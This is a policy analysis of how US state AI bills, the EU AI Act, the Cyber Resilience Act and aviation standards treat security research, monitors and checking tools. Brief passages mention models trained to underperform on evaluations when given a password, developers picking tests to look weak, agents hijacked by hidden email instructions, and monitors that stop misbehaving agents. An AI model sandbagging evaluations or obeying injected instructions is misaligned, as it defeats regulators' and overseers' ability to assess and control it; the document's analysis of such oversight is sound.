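None of these texts makes security researchers liable, but *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a comparison by the researcher advocacy project Disclose.io, argues that researchers could still suffer. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, and under most of the texts it has no reason to ask whether the user has permission.

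Disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage doesn't cover an ordinary penetration test. But it argues that developers reduce the risk by restricting abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, rather than at the threshold itself, and that authorised testers need those abilities too.

Disclose.io calls this an inference and says AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. The question is therefore whether the laws make the filters stricter.

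The texts give the argument some support. A large developer in California can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises to block requests for exploits, an employee who wants to loosen the filter for testers has to explain why that isn't a violation. But the developer writes the framework and could include an exception for verified testers.

Experience in 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face found that hosted models refused to help it investigate a break-in. This shows that defenders face a real burden, but not that state law caused it. After the June export order, Anthropic's new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often than the old one. This is better evidence that official pressure can make filters stricter, but the order had taken two products off the market, which is much stronger pressure than a duty to publish a framework.

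However, SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The law evidently didn't stop either company from treating approved defenders differently from other users. Freelance testers may benefit less from this, because they may not get approved.

The laws themselves may produce better evidence, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then see whether companies cite state law when they tighten their rules on hacking. Researchers could also send the same security requests to models from developers above and below the $500 million threshold. If the larger developers' models refused more often, that would fit Disclose.io's argument, although large companies also have more to lose from bad publicity.

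### The case for leaving out a safe harbour

Disclose.io found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills. This omission matters less than it seems, because these laws don't punish researchers. Researchers' legal risks come from hacking law, copyright law and terms of service, and a state can't remove liability under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by amending a law about frontier models.

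Disclose.io has a different rule in mind, under which a developer may not treat an authorised test as misuse. This would in effect be a duty to serve certain customers. While the user waited for an answer, the developer would have to check contracts it had never seen, for systems it didn't own. Anyone could forge a contract, just as APT31 invented a research project. The developer would help a criminal if it accepted a forged contract and break the law if it rejected a genuine one.

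Such a duty would also be out of place in a statute like SB 53. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature describes the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. The governor had already vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and a fight over who may use models for hacking would have made another veto more likely.

These arguments are persuasive against a duty to serve testers, but they don't justify leaving "cyberattack" undefined. Adding Connecticut's words about authorisation would only remove one excuse for treating a lawful test as part of a catastrophic risk. It wouldn't give anyone immunity or force any company to answer a request. New York might be able to make this change without a new statute, because the office that runs the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it. California's officials must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and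 their developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but this requirement doesn't cover "cyberattack".

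## How the EU AI Act classifies monitors, detectors and tests

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases a developer's duties mainly on what a system is meant to do, whereas the US state laws base them on training compute and revenue. A company that sells a small system for choosing between job applicants has many duties under the Act, while one that sells a much larger system for recommending films has very few. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have separate duties that apply whatever their customers use the models for. These duties are heavier for the most capable models, which officials identify partly by whether training took more than 10^25 operations.

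The Act has no category for oversight tools. A monitor or detector gets lighter treatment if its use is not on the list of regulated uses, or if it fits one of several scattered exceptions. The drafters wrote most of these exceptions with human decisions, bank fraud or ordinary cybersecurity in mind, which makes them a rather awkward fit for tools that check AI systems.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

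"High-risk" is the Act's term for the most heavily regulated systems that companies may still sell. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems.

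The Act does not impose lighter duties on a tool just because it detects misconduct. Annex III includes systems that detect student cheating during tests and systems that help police evaluate evidence. These tools are used to judge people, who can lose a degree or their freedom because of a mistake.

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

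Much of the detail on classification comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation. The Commission wrote the draft before the July amendments became law. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, it planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

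### Reviewing decisions that people have already made

Article 6(3) lets a provider classify a system with an Annex III use as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions, which include performing a narrow procedural task, preparing material for a later assessment, and improving work that a person has finished.

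The remaining condition, the most useful for oversight, covers a system "intended to detect decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns". The system must not be meant to "replace or influence the previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. The Act's example is a program that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies.

The European Commission reads this condition narrowly. The person must have finished the assessment, and the tool may only compare it with earlier ones. Suppose a university's tool detects that staff rejected an applicant whose marks were better than those of most people admitted the year before. The tool may flag and explain the difference, and a member of staff can then reopen the file. It may not work out its own admission criteria and propose a new decision.

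A provider loses the exemption if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their work, reliability or behaviour. For example, the Commission says a tool stays high-risk if it compares recruiters' decisions with earlier patterns but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Most bias checks begin by sorting people by age or sex, which is not necessarily profiling on its own.

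The limit stops employers from disguising staff surveillance as an audit, but it also makes some useful audits harder. For example, a tool can report that a department has started rejecting more women, but tracing this to one recruiter comes close to evaluating that recruiter's behaviour.

### Detectors for fraud and cyberattacks

Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those used "for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A typical fraud detector looks for forged payslips or altered identity cards. The European Commission says the exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, but it still applies if a bank also uses the system's output when assessing credit.

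The Act treats fraud detectors generously. A false fraud alert can stop an honest person from getting a mortgage, just as a low credit score can, yet only the maker of the credit-scoring system has high-risk duties. Lawmakers may have wanted banks to update their detectors as quickly as criminals change their methods. That is a reason to make the procedure faster, but hardly a reason to give applicants less protection against mistakes.

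The exception applies only to the entry on credit, so it doesn't cover tools that look for fraud in benefit claims. It also doesn't cover tools that detect money laundering, but those are outside the credit entry unless they also assess creditworthiness.

In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Recital 55, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, distinguishes safety components from components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The July amendments made the distinction clearer by narrowing the definition of a safety component. The provider must now intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A program that warns customers about stolen passwords, for example, does not have this purpose.

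Some infrastructure monitors are high-risk because of what they oversee. The Commission treats an AI system as a safety component if it is meant to supervise "another system that performs a safety function". If one AI system shuts down overheating equipment in a power station and a second watches the first for faults, both can be high-risk. It makes sense for both to carry the same duties, because the operator relies on both to prevent the same accident. These duties apply only to operators that a member state has officially identified as critical, and the Commission would also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm.

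### Research, testing and bias checks

Article 2 excludes from the Act AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as well as "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with the July changes, shows the research exclusion unchanged. The firm's markup of the Commission's earlier proposal, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, shows no change to the testing exclusion. Both exclusions have applied since February 2025.

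The testing exclusion covers testing itself but not the tools used for it. When a developer red-teams an unreleased hiring system, the red-teaming is outside the Act. But the company that sold the red-teaming software has put a product on the market and must classify it separately. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so trying out a hiring system on real applicants falls under the Act even if the developer calls it an experiment.

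This exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, since the model was unreleased and OpenAI meant to keep it in a closed environment. The exclusion therefore has much the same gap as the one for "structured testing" in the AI Kill Switch Act.

Lawmakers permitted the use of sensitive data for bias checks instead of excluding those checks from the Act. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to use data about people's health, ethnicity, religion and certain other sensitive subjects. But a company cannot check whether its hiring system rejects disabled applicants more often than others without knowing which applicants are disabled. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The July amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk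 systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Companies can already use it, although the high-risk duties have not started.

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* allows this use only "to the extent strictly necessary" and only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. Companies must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" standard, according to the National Law Review.

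Article 4a gives its permission only to providers and deployers, so an independent researcher who suspects bias in somebody else's system cannot rely on it. Such researchers therefore have a weaker legal basis for checking than providers and deployers do, even though they have fewer conflicts of interest. An auditor hired by the provider may also have trouble, because other parties may not see the data and it is unclear whether someone working on the provider's behalf counts as one.

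The July amendments also banned AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that foreseeably produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council say in a recital that the ban should not prevent legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" to check whether a system complies. But testers still depend on a defence in national criminal law, so the recital does not make them any safer in countries without a defence like the one Britain is creating.

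### Four tools, step by step

To classify a tool, its provider must determine whether it is an AI system, whether Article 2 excludes it, whether Annex III lists its intended purpose, and whether an exemption applies.

A monitor might review a hiring system's past decisions every three months for signs that the system treats men and women differently. If the monitor only calculates acceptance rates by rules that people wrote, it probably isn't an AI system, and the Act doesn't apply. If it learns to recognise suspicious patterns, it needs to be checked against the entry for "recruitment or selection of natural persons". The European Commission gives a similar example of a tool that audits past hiring decisions. It places the tool within this entry but exempts it under Article 6(3) because the tool uses anonymised data and examines only completed human assessments.

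But the Commission's example is a tool for auditing people, and this monitor audits a machine. The exemption applies if a recruiter made each final decision after seeing the hiring system's scores, because there is then a completed human assessment. If the system rejected applicants automatically, there is no such assessment, so on a literal reading the exemption does not apply.

The provider could then argue that the monitor is not used for recruitment. The Commission accepts this argument for a tool that finds discriminatory wording in job advertisements, so the monitor is probably not high-risk in either case. Still, it is odd that an AI law gives a clearer exemption to a tool for checking people than to one for checking AI. If the monitor also rated individual recruiters, it would lose the exemption, and rating staff is itself an Annex III use.

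A monitor that works live and blocks the hiring system's decisions is much easier to classify. The Commission considers it enough that a tool "appreciably influences the decision-making process", and this monitor can stop a decision. None of the four conditions in Article 6(3) exempts it, because it acts without waiting for a person to finish an assessment, it changes outcomes, and judging whether a decision is discriminatory is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task. The high-risk duties will therefore apply to it from 2 December 2027. Letting a recruiter override it would not change this, because the Commission says adding a human does not by itself make a system low-risk.

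The provider might keep the exemption if the monitor sends an alert instead of blocking anything. In the Commission's example, a tool that profiles recruiters works "before recruitment is completed". The Commission still thinks the tool could have met the condition on decision patterns if it had not profiled anyone. A monitor might therefore qualify if it alerts a recruiter after they have finished assessing an applicant but before anyone gets the job.

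The heaviest duties therefore fall on the blocking monitor, which could help applicants most because a quarterly review comes too late for someone rejected in January. That is a real drawback, but it still seems right to give the blocking monitor the same duties as the hiring system. The monitor has as much power over the applicant, and if it is biased, it can block fair decisions and let unfair ones through.

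A cybersecurity detector in a power grid is not high-risk if security is its only purpose. The Commission gives a very similar example of a tool that watches network traffic, warns staff about intrusions or malware, and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. Acting automatically does not make such a tool high-risk, because the Commission also excludes decoy systems that neutralise attacks in real time. The detector could become high-risk if its provider also intended it to prevent fires by shutting down equipment. Its maker may still have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

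The boundary is much less clear for tools that look for other faults in the grid. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on matters such as shutdowns. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because this system "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A seller's product could easily fit both descriptions, so a security company has a reason not to offer fault detection, even if its software could do it well.

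The last tool is a general language model that a company uses only to grade other models, as AVISE uses its judging model. Whatever the company uses it for, the model's developer has the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Grading other models is not on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, whose entries on evaluating students, job applicants and workers cover only people, so neither the developer nor the company has high-risk duties for this use. The developer can't use the research exclusion to avoid its general-purpose duties, because it did not build the model solely for research. A university that trained its own grader only to study other models could probably use that exclusion.

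The grader's classification also depends on how its seller describes it. If the seller advertises it as able to evaluate "any text" and does not rule out exam essays or job applications, the European Commission would deem its purpose "to also encompass high-risk use cases". If the seller clearly limits it to grading AI models and a school uses it to mark exams anyway, the school takes on the provider's duties.

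### When a monitor counts as part of the system it checks

A provider can't always classify a monitor separately from the AI systems it works with. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their "combined intended purpose or joint outputs" materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combined system has a high-risk use, every part of it is high-risk, including any part that would have been exempt alone. A component can stay outside the combined system if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed into decisions about individuals. Whether a monitor counts as part of the system therefore depends on where its output goes, not on which server it runs on.

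The monitor that reviews hiring decisions every three months remains separate from the hiring system if it only sends a report to the head of personnel. But if its findings automatically raise or lower the hiring system's pass mark, the two would probably count as one system, because the findings affect the next group of applicants.

The classification is less clear when a developer reads the monitor's report and retrains the hiring system. The monitor has then influenced later decisions, but only through a person who was free to ignore the report. Treating the two as a single system for that reason alone would be a mistake, because every audit that led to an improvement would then become part of the system it had audited.

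Assessing a built-in monitor together with its system can reveal problems that examining the monitor alone would miss, because a monitor can work well in its maker's tests and badly with a particular hiring system. But this approach may discourage employers from adding monitors. An employer that connects another company's blocking monitor to a hiring system it has bought may have made a "substantial modification", which would make the employer the provider of the whole system, with heavier duties than a deployer has. The hiring system's original provider could prevent this by planning for such monitors in its own conformity assessment, since a change that the assessment already covers is not a substantial modification.

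### Reshaping a product to avoid duties

Yew and colleagues examine how companies might arrange their products to escape the Act's duties without breaking the law. They call this "avoision", because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Several of the strategies they describe would suit a company that makes monitors.

A company could present its work as research. Yew and colleagues point out that the research exclusion does not clearly rule out commercial research, and that data and models can move from research teams into products. They compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The strategy seems less powerful for a monitor than this comparison suggests, because research is no longer the monitor's sole purpose once a company sells it to employers, and the testing exclusion would have covered most of the earlier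 work anyway. The research label is more useful for a long pilot that never officially becomes a product.

Another strategy is to sell a specialised system as a general-purpose one. Yew and colleagues give the example of an educational system marketed as a general model that has education among its many uses. The maker of a blocking monitor could similarly call it a general text classifier and leave employers to discover that it works on hiring decisions. The Commission's draft, written a year after their paper, closes much of this gap. Under the draft, a provider that presents a system as broadly useful has to exclude high-risk uses consistently. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes those uses.

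A company can also describe its product too narrowly. This is probably the most serious problem for monitors, because the same software can often review old decisions or block new ones. A maker could label its monitor "for past decisions only" while knowing that customers can easily connect it to live decisions. A customer that does so changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider, so the provider's duties pass to an employer that did not build the monitor and may be unable to document how it works.

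Other strategies add a step between the AI and the decision. A company might pay someone to approve each of the monitor's recommendations and then claim that a human decides. The Commission says that human review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" for the exemption on past decisions to apply, but an outsider would struggle to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

A company might also use AI to write thousands of blocking rules and have ordinary software apply them. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI washing", because the company hides its use of AI instead of boasting about it. This tactic could put a monitor outside the Act's definition of an AI system while still exposing applicants to much the same errors.

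Developers of general-purpose models can also use evaluations to avoid duties. Officials can use test results to decide whether a model belongs in the most heavily regulated group. Yew and colleagues warn that a developer could choose tests on which its model looks weak, or train the model to underperform. They cite research showing that GPT-4 and Claude could be trained to change their test performance when given a password.

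Most of this is prediction. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of the Act, and they rely heavily on precedents from other industries. Because of the postponement to December 2027, companies still have little reason to disguise a high-risk monitor. But the strategies are cheap compared with a compliance bill that could reach €400,000, so some companies will probably try them.

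### The reply from documentation and registration

Defenders of the Act can reply that providers cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption in secret. Before selling an exempt system, the provider must write down its intended purpose, why it falls within Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties. The European Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy.

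If a company labels its monitor "for past decisions only", the label becomes a written commitment that an authority can compare with the company's advertising and with how its customers use the monitor. The advertising has legal weight because promotional material helps determine a system's intended purpose.

In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council kept registration but cut the amount of information that providers must submit. They called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission had proposed to reduce the burden on providers of exempt systems, according to a summary on IPEX, a document exchange for the EU's parliaments.

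The duty to document and register applies only to providers that use Article 6(3). A tool can get lighter treatment in several other ways that leave no similar record.

| Reason for lighter treatment | Record required by the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews completed human decisions | Written assessment and entry in the EU database |
| Detects financial fraud in credit applications | None for the exception |
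| Used only for cybersecurity | None for the exception |
| Built only for scientific research | None |
| Tests a system before release | None |
| Uses sensitive data to find bias | Reasons why the data was strictly necessary |

The registration rules favor companies that make bolder claims about their tools. A company that admits its hiring monitor is used in recruitment, but claims the exemption for reviewing past decisions, has to register it, while a company that insists the same monitor has nothing to do with recruitment does not. Authorities can still investigate the second company, but they first have to learn that the monitor exists.

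Yew and colleagues suggest that independent assessors, not the companies, should carry out risk assessments. That would catch more false labels, but the cost could put small monitor makers out of business. It would be cheaper to have companies publish a short notice when they sell an AI tool for use in an Annex III area and think the duties don't apply, naming the tool, its purpose and the exception claimed. Purely internal research and testing could be exempt, since there is no customer to protect and a public list would reveal unreleased products.

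## Stricter duties for security software under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules leave out critical infrastructure tools that are used only for cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act, however, is stricter with many such tools than with ordinary software. From December 2027, for example, a company that sells a firewall in the EU will normally need an outside body to assess it, while the maker of a photo editor can assess its own product.

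The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect the data their products handle, and fix new flaws for as long as they expect customers to use the product. That period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

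### Four classes of product

The law firm Alston & Bird notes that most products fall in the lowest-risk "default" class. Two classes of "important" products and one class of "critical" products rank above it.

| Class | Security tools | Other products | Conformity assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Tools not on the lists, such as vulnerability scanners | Most software | By the maker |
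| Important, class I | Antivirus software, security-event monitoring, password managers | Browsers, operating systems, routers, some connected toys | By the maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise by an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention | Hypervisors, tamper-resistant chips | By an outside body, or through an EU certification scheme |
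| Critical | Hardware security boxes, smartcards | Smart meter gateways | EU certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

Security-event monitoring software gathers logs from many sources and looks for signs of an attack.

The classes differ in how a maker shows that its product meets the security requirements. The requirements are the same for every class, although makers must adapt their precautions to the risk. A maker that assesses its own product documents the design, risks and tests, then declares on its own responsibility that the product complies. When an outside body does the assessment, it typically examines those documents, tests samples and later audits how the maker deals with new flaws.

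A product's class depends on its core function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes each category, a router with a built-in firewall is still a router, so it stays in class I.

### Why security tools get more scrutiny

A product can be "important" because it mainly performs a function critical to the security of other products, such as detecting intrusions, or because it could "disrupt, control or cause damage to a large number of other products", as a network management system could.

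Many security tools fit both descriptions because they need wide access to do their work. An antivirus program, for example, must be able to read and delete a computer's files. An attacker who takes over the program's updates can do the same on every computer that runs it. Taking over a photo editor's updates would usually give the attacker much less access.

Lawmakers based the lists on the damage a product could do if it failed or an attacker took it over. They didn't single out security companies, since the lists also include smart door locks and fitness trackers. This test works better than one based on good intentions, because a maker can't escape the duties by pointing out that its product protects people. The duties fall on suppliers, so a researcher who only uses a firewall or a scanner has none.

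### Reporting since September 2026

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies had mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily until then.

A maker must now report any flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and details within 72 hours. It must then send a final report, which is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, and within a month of the detailed notice for an incident. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users.

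These duties also cover products sold before the Act applied. Makers don't have to report a flaw just because a good-faith tester has found it.

### Lighter rules for open-source software

The Act does not cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company can supply software commercially without charging for it, for instance by using a free program to bring customers to a platform that earns money.

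Lawmakers created a separate category, "open-source software stewards", for foundations and other organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents when its own development work or systems are involved. It doesn't have to assess whether the software conforms to the Act, and authorities can't fine it for any breach of the Act.

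Stewards also have more time, because the article that covers them does not apply until December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "all entities must now report", but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* more precisely includes stewards only "once applicable".

Companies that sell open-source products get a smaller concession. They can assess their own products, even in class II, if they publish their technical documentation. Outsiders can then check the documents for mistakes, though no one is required to.

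### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects companies' computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices* describes the update as a content update that included malware signatures, the patterns used to recognise malware. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, where a single error can stop the whole machine, and computers that received the update crashed.

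Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still broad because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

It isn't obvious which class Falcon would be in. As antivirus software it would be in class I, but class II includes intrusion detection systems that "actively respond" to an intrusion, even if they run on individual computers, according to the Commission's descriptions reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025).

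If CrowdStrike sent out the same update in 2028, the update would probably violate the requirement to protect the availability of a product's essential functions. CrowdStrike would also have to test Falcon's security regularly and distribute its updates securely. But the secure distribution requirement is mainly meant to stop attackers from tampering with updates, and nobody tampered with this one.

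An outside assessment would have helped only if the assessor had looked closely at how CrowdStrike tested its updates. Assessors don't check every update. Trying the update on a few machines first would probably have been the most useful precaution, but the Act doesn't explicitly require makers to do this. A report within 24 hours would have done little for the airlines, because they already knew their computers were down.

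The Act's rules on updates could make such an outage more likely. They favour automatic security updates, which users can postpone, because an outdated computer is easier to attack. Lawmakers made an exception for professional networks where users wouldn't expect automatic updates, especially if an update could interfere with critical operations. A hospital that had postponed the July update would have avoided the crash, but if it postponed every update, its security software would be slower to recognise new malware.

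### The compromised Trivy scanner

In the March 2026 attack that exposed European Commission data, hackers used the security scanner Trivy to deliver malware to its users. InfoQ's *Open Source Security Tool Trivy Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the malicious release to 19 March. The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags for a component that runs Trivy automatically, according to batch12's *Trivy Security Tool Supply Chain Compromised by Threat Actor in March 2026*. Automated systems use these tags to fetch a particular release, so a company that had deliberately stayed on an older version could still receive the malware.

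Field Effect's *Trivy breach* (2026) notes that the scanner appeared to work normally while malware stole users' credentials.

Vulnerability scanners such as Trivy are not on the Act's lists of important or critical products. Even a commercial scanner would therefore be in the default class, and its maker could assess its compliance without an outside body. This is strange, because a scanner with access to companies' keys can do far more damage than most of the connected toys in class I. The Commission can add categories to the lists, and scanners seem to qualify, since companies rely on them to secure other products.

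Trivy is also free and open source. Aqua Security, the company behind it, would be a maker under the Act if it supplies Trivy commercially, and otherwise probably a steward. A maker has to distribute updates securely. That duty might have prevented the attack, because the attackers used stolen credentials to publish their versions. A steward would only need a policy that encourages secure development.

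Once the steward rules apply, Aqua would have to report a similar attack whichever role it held. The European Union gives malicious code in a company's update channel as an example of a severe incident. But the first warning could come too late to stop people from downloading the malware, because the Act allows 24 hours to send it. According to batch12, the malicious release was available for about three hours and the altered component for about 12.

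A next-day warning would still have been useful, because stolen keys work until their owners replace them. An earlier report might have helped more, since Field Effect says the attack began weeks before Aqua reported the compromise on 22 March. But Aqua could have reported the early stages only if it had recognised how serious they were.

So under the Act, Falcon would probably undergo the stricter assessment, which might well have missed the fault in its update. Trivy would undergo the lighter one, although a hijacked update channel is the kind of failure the Act is meant to prevent.

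### Slower updates and small makers

Companies that make security tools can object that outside assessment will slow them down. Attackers change their methods constantly, and customers are exposed while a company waits for approval.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to urgent fixes. Under the Act, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose is not a "substantial modification", so it doesn't normally require a new assessment. New malware signatures for an antivirus program should qualify as this kind of update.

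The objection is stronger for new features. If an outside body has certified a product's design, the maker must tell that body about any change that may affect compliance and get its approval. A company that adds an AI system for blocking suspicious programs might have to wait for approval while attackers use the technique that the feature would stop.

How long companies wait for outside assessment will depend partly on how many assessors are available. The Act asks member states to try to have enough by 11 December 2026, a year before most of the rules apply. Makers of class I products, such as antivirus software, can avoid outside assessment only by applying recognised standards in full. If those standards are late, antivirus companies will have to compete with firewall companies for the same assessors.

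Small companies get reduced assessment fees and simpler paperwork, and they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. But they aren't exempt from outside assessment, so a three-person company that sells a firewall needs an assessor just as a large one does. A lower fee won't give it the staff to prepare.

That still seems fair for a firewall, because a failure harms the customer just as much when the maker is small. But the cost could drive some small makers out of the market, leaving more customers dependent on the same few products. The CrowdStrike outage showed how dangerous that can be. There is no evidence yet of how large this effect will be, because the assessment rules are not in force.

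### An AI monitor that can stop other agents

A company might buy an AI monitor to watch its other AI agents. The monitor would read logs from the company's email, databases and code, and could stop an agent that misbehaves. None of the Commission's descriptions mentions such a product, so its class would depend on its core function.

| What the monitor mainly does | Closest category | Probable class |
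| --- | --- | --- |
| Combines logs and alerts security staff | Security-event monitoring | Important, class I |
| Controls which systems each agent can use | Privileged access management | Important, class I |
| Detects and blocks intruders, including hijacked agents | Intrusion prevention | Important, class II |
| Pauses agents that make mistakes | None | Default |

A monitor that only reads logs and sends security alerts fits the description of security-event monitoring well. If it can also stop agents, its class is less certain. The European Commission generally does not count software as security-event monitoring if its main job is to coordinate and automate the response to an attack, even if it also gathers and analyses security data. The maker of an AI monitor that can stop agents could therefore argue that its product belongs in the default class instead of class I. The more powerful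 monitor would then get a lighter assessment.

Officials could reply that the monitor is an intrusion prevention system and belongs in class II. This is convincing if an outsider has hijacked an agent, for example with instructions hidden in an email, but less so if an agent the company installed itself deletes the wrong database, because nobody has broken in. The same monitor might have to handle both cases, and its class could depend on which one the maker emphasises in its documentation.

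The reasons for the stricter classes suggest that this monitor should be in one. An attacker who controlled it could read much of the company's data, stop its agents, or let a hijacked agent continue. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding a category for software that supervises AI agents and can interrupt them.

Even that would leave some monitors outside the Act. A monitor that a company builds only for its own use isn't covered, because the company isn't supplying it to anyone. A monitor that runs entirely on the seller's servers may count as a cloud service, which comes under a separate EU directive. The Act does cover the seller's servers if they support a product that the customer installs, such as a log collector that can't work without them.

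Some monitors will come under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. A monitor that blocks hiring decisions might be one. The maker of such a monitor can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by showing that the monitor meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, but must also consider attacks specific to AI, such as corrupted training data. If the monitor is in class II, its security needs an outside check even where the AI Act allows self-assessment. That check would cover how well the monitor resists attackers, but not how many misbehaving agents it misses.

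## Rules on how reliable a checking tool must be

Few laws deal with how often a checking tool misses what it is supposed to catch, but aviation has had rules on this for decades. They cover programs that build or check aircraft software, and they are stricter for a checking program when engineers use it to justify skipping another check.

### How aviation grades its tools

The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA approved in 2011. US and European regulators accept it, through the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. DO-178C assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst result of a failure. A failure of Level A software could cause a crash, while a failure at Level D would have only minor effects.

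Engineers use other programs to write and test this software. Sometimes they must first "qualify" such a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for a particular job. According to FAS, an industry forum on aeronautical software, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. If an engineer checks everything the tool produces, it needs no qualification.

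A companion standard, DO-330, sets out five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and how the tool could affect it. The levels below come from *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools.

| Level of the aircraft software | Tool's output goes into the aircraft, so it could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and engineers drop a different step because of it | Tool could miss an error, and replaces only the check it automates |
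| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A faulty tool that writes flight code can put a mistake into the aircraft, while a faulty checking tool does harm only if the code already contains a mistake that the tool and every later check miss. That is a good reason to require less of checking tools, but it is weaker when engineers drop one of the later checks, which is the case the middle column covers.

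The previous version of the standard, DO-178B, had no middle column. It sorted tools into development tools and verification tools, and verification tools got the lighter treatment no matter how much other work engineers stopped doing because of them. Ibrahim and Durak (2021) note that this division no longer determines a tool's qualification level.

### One analyser, two levels

Suppose a team writing Level A flight-control software buys a program that checks source code for overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. Engineers would otherwise look for overflow when they review the code by hand.

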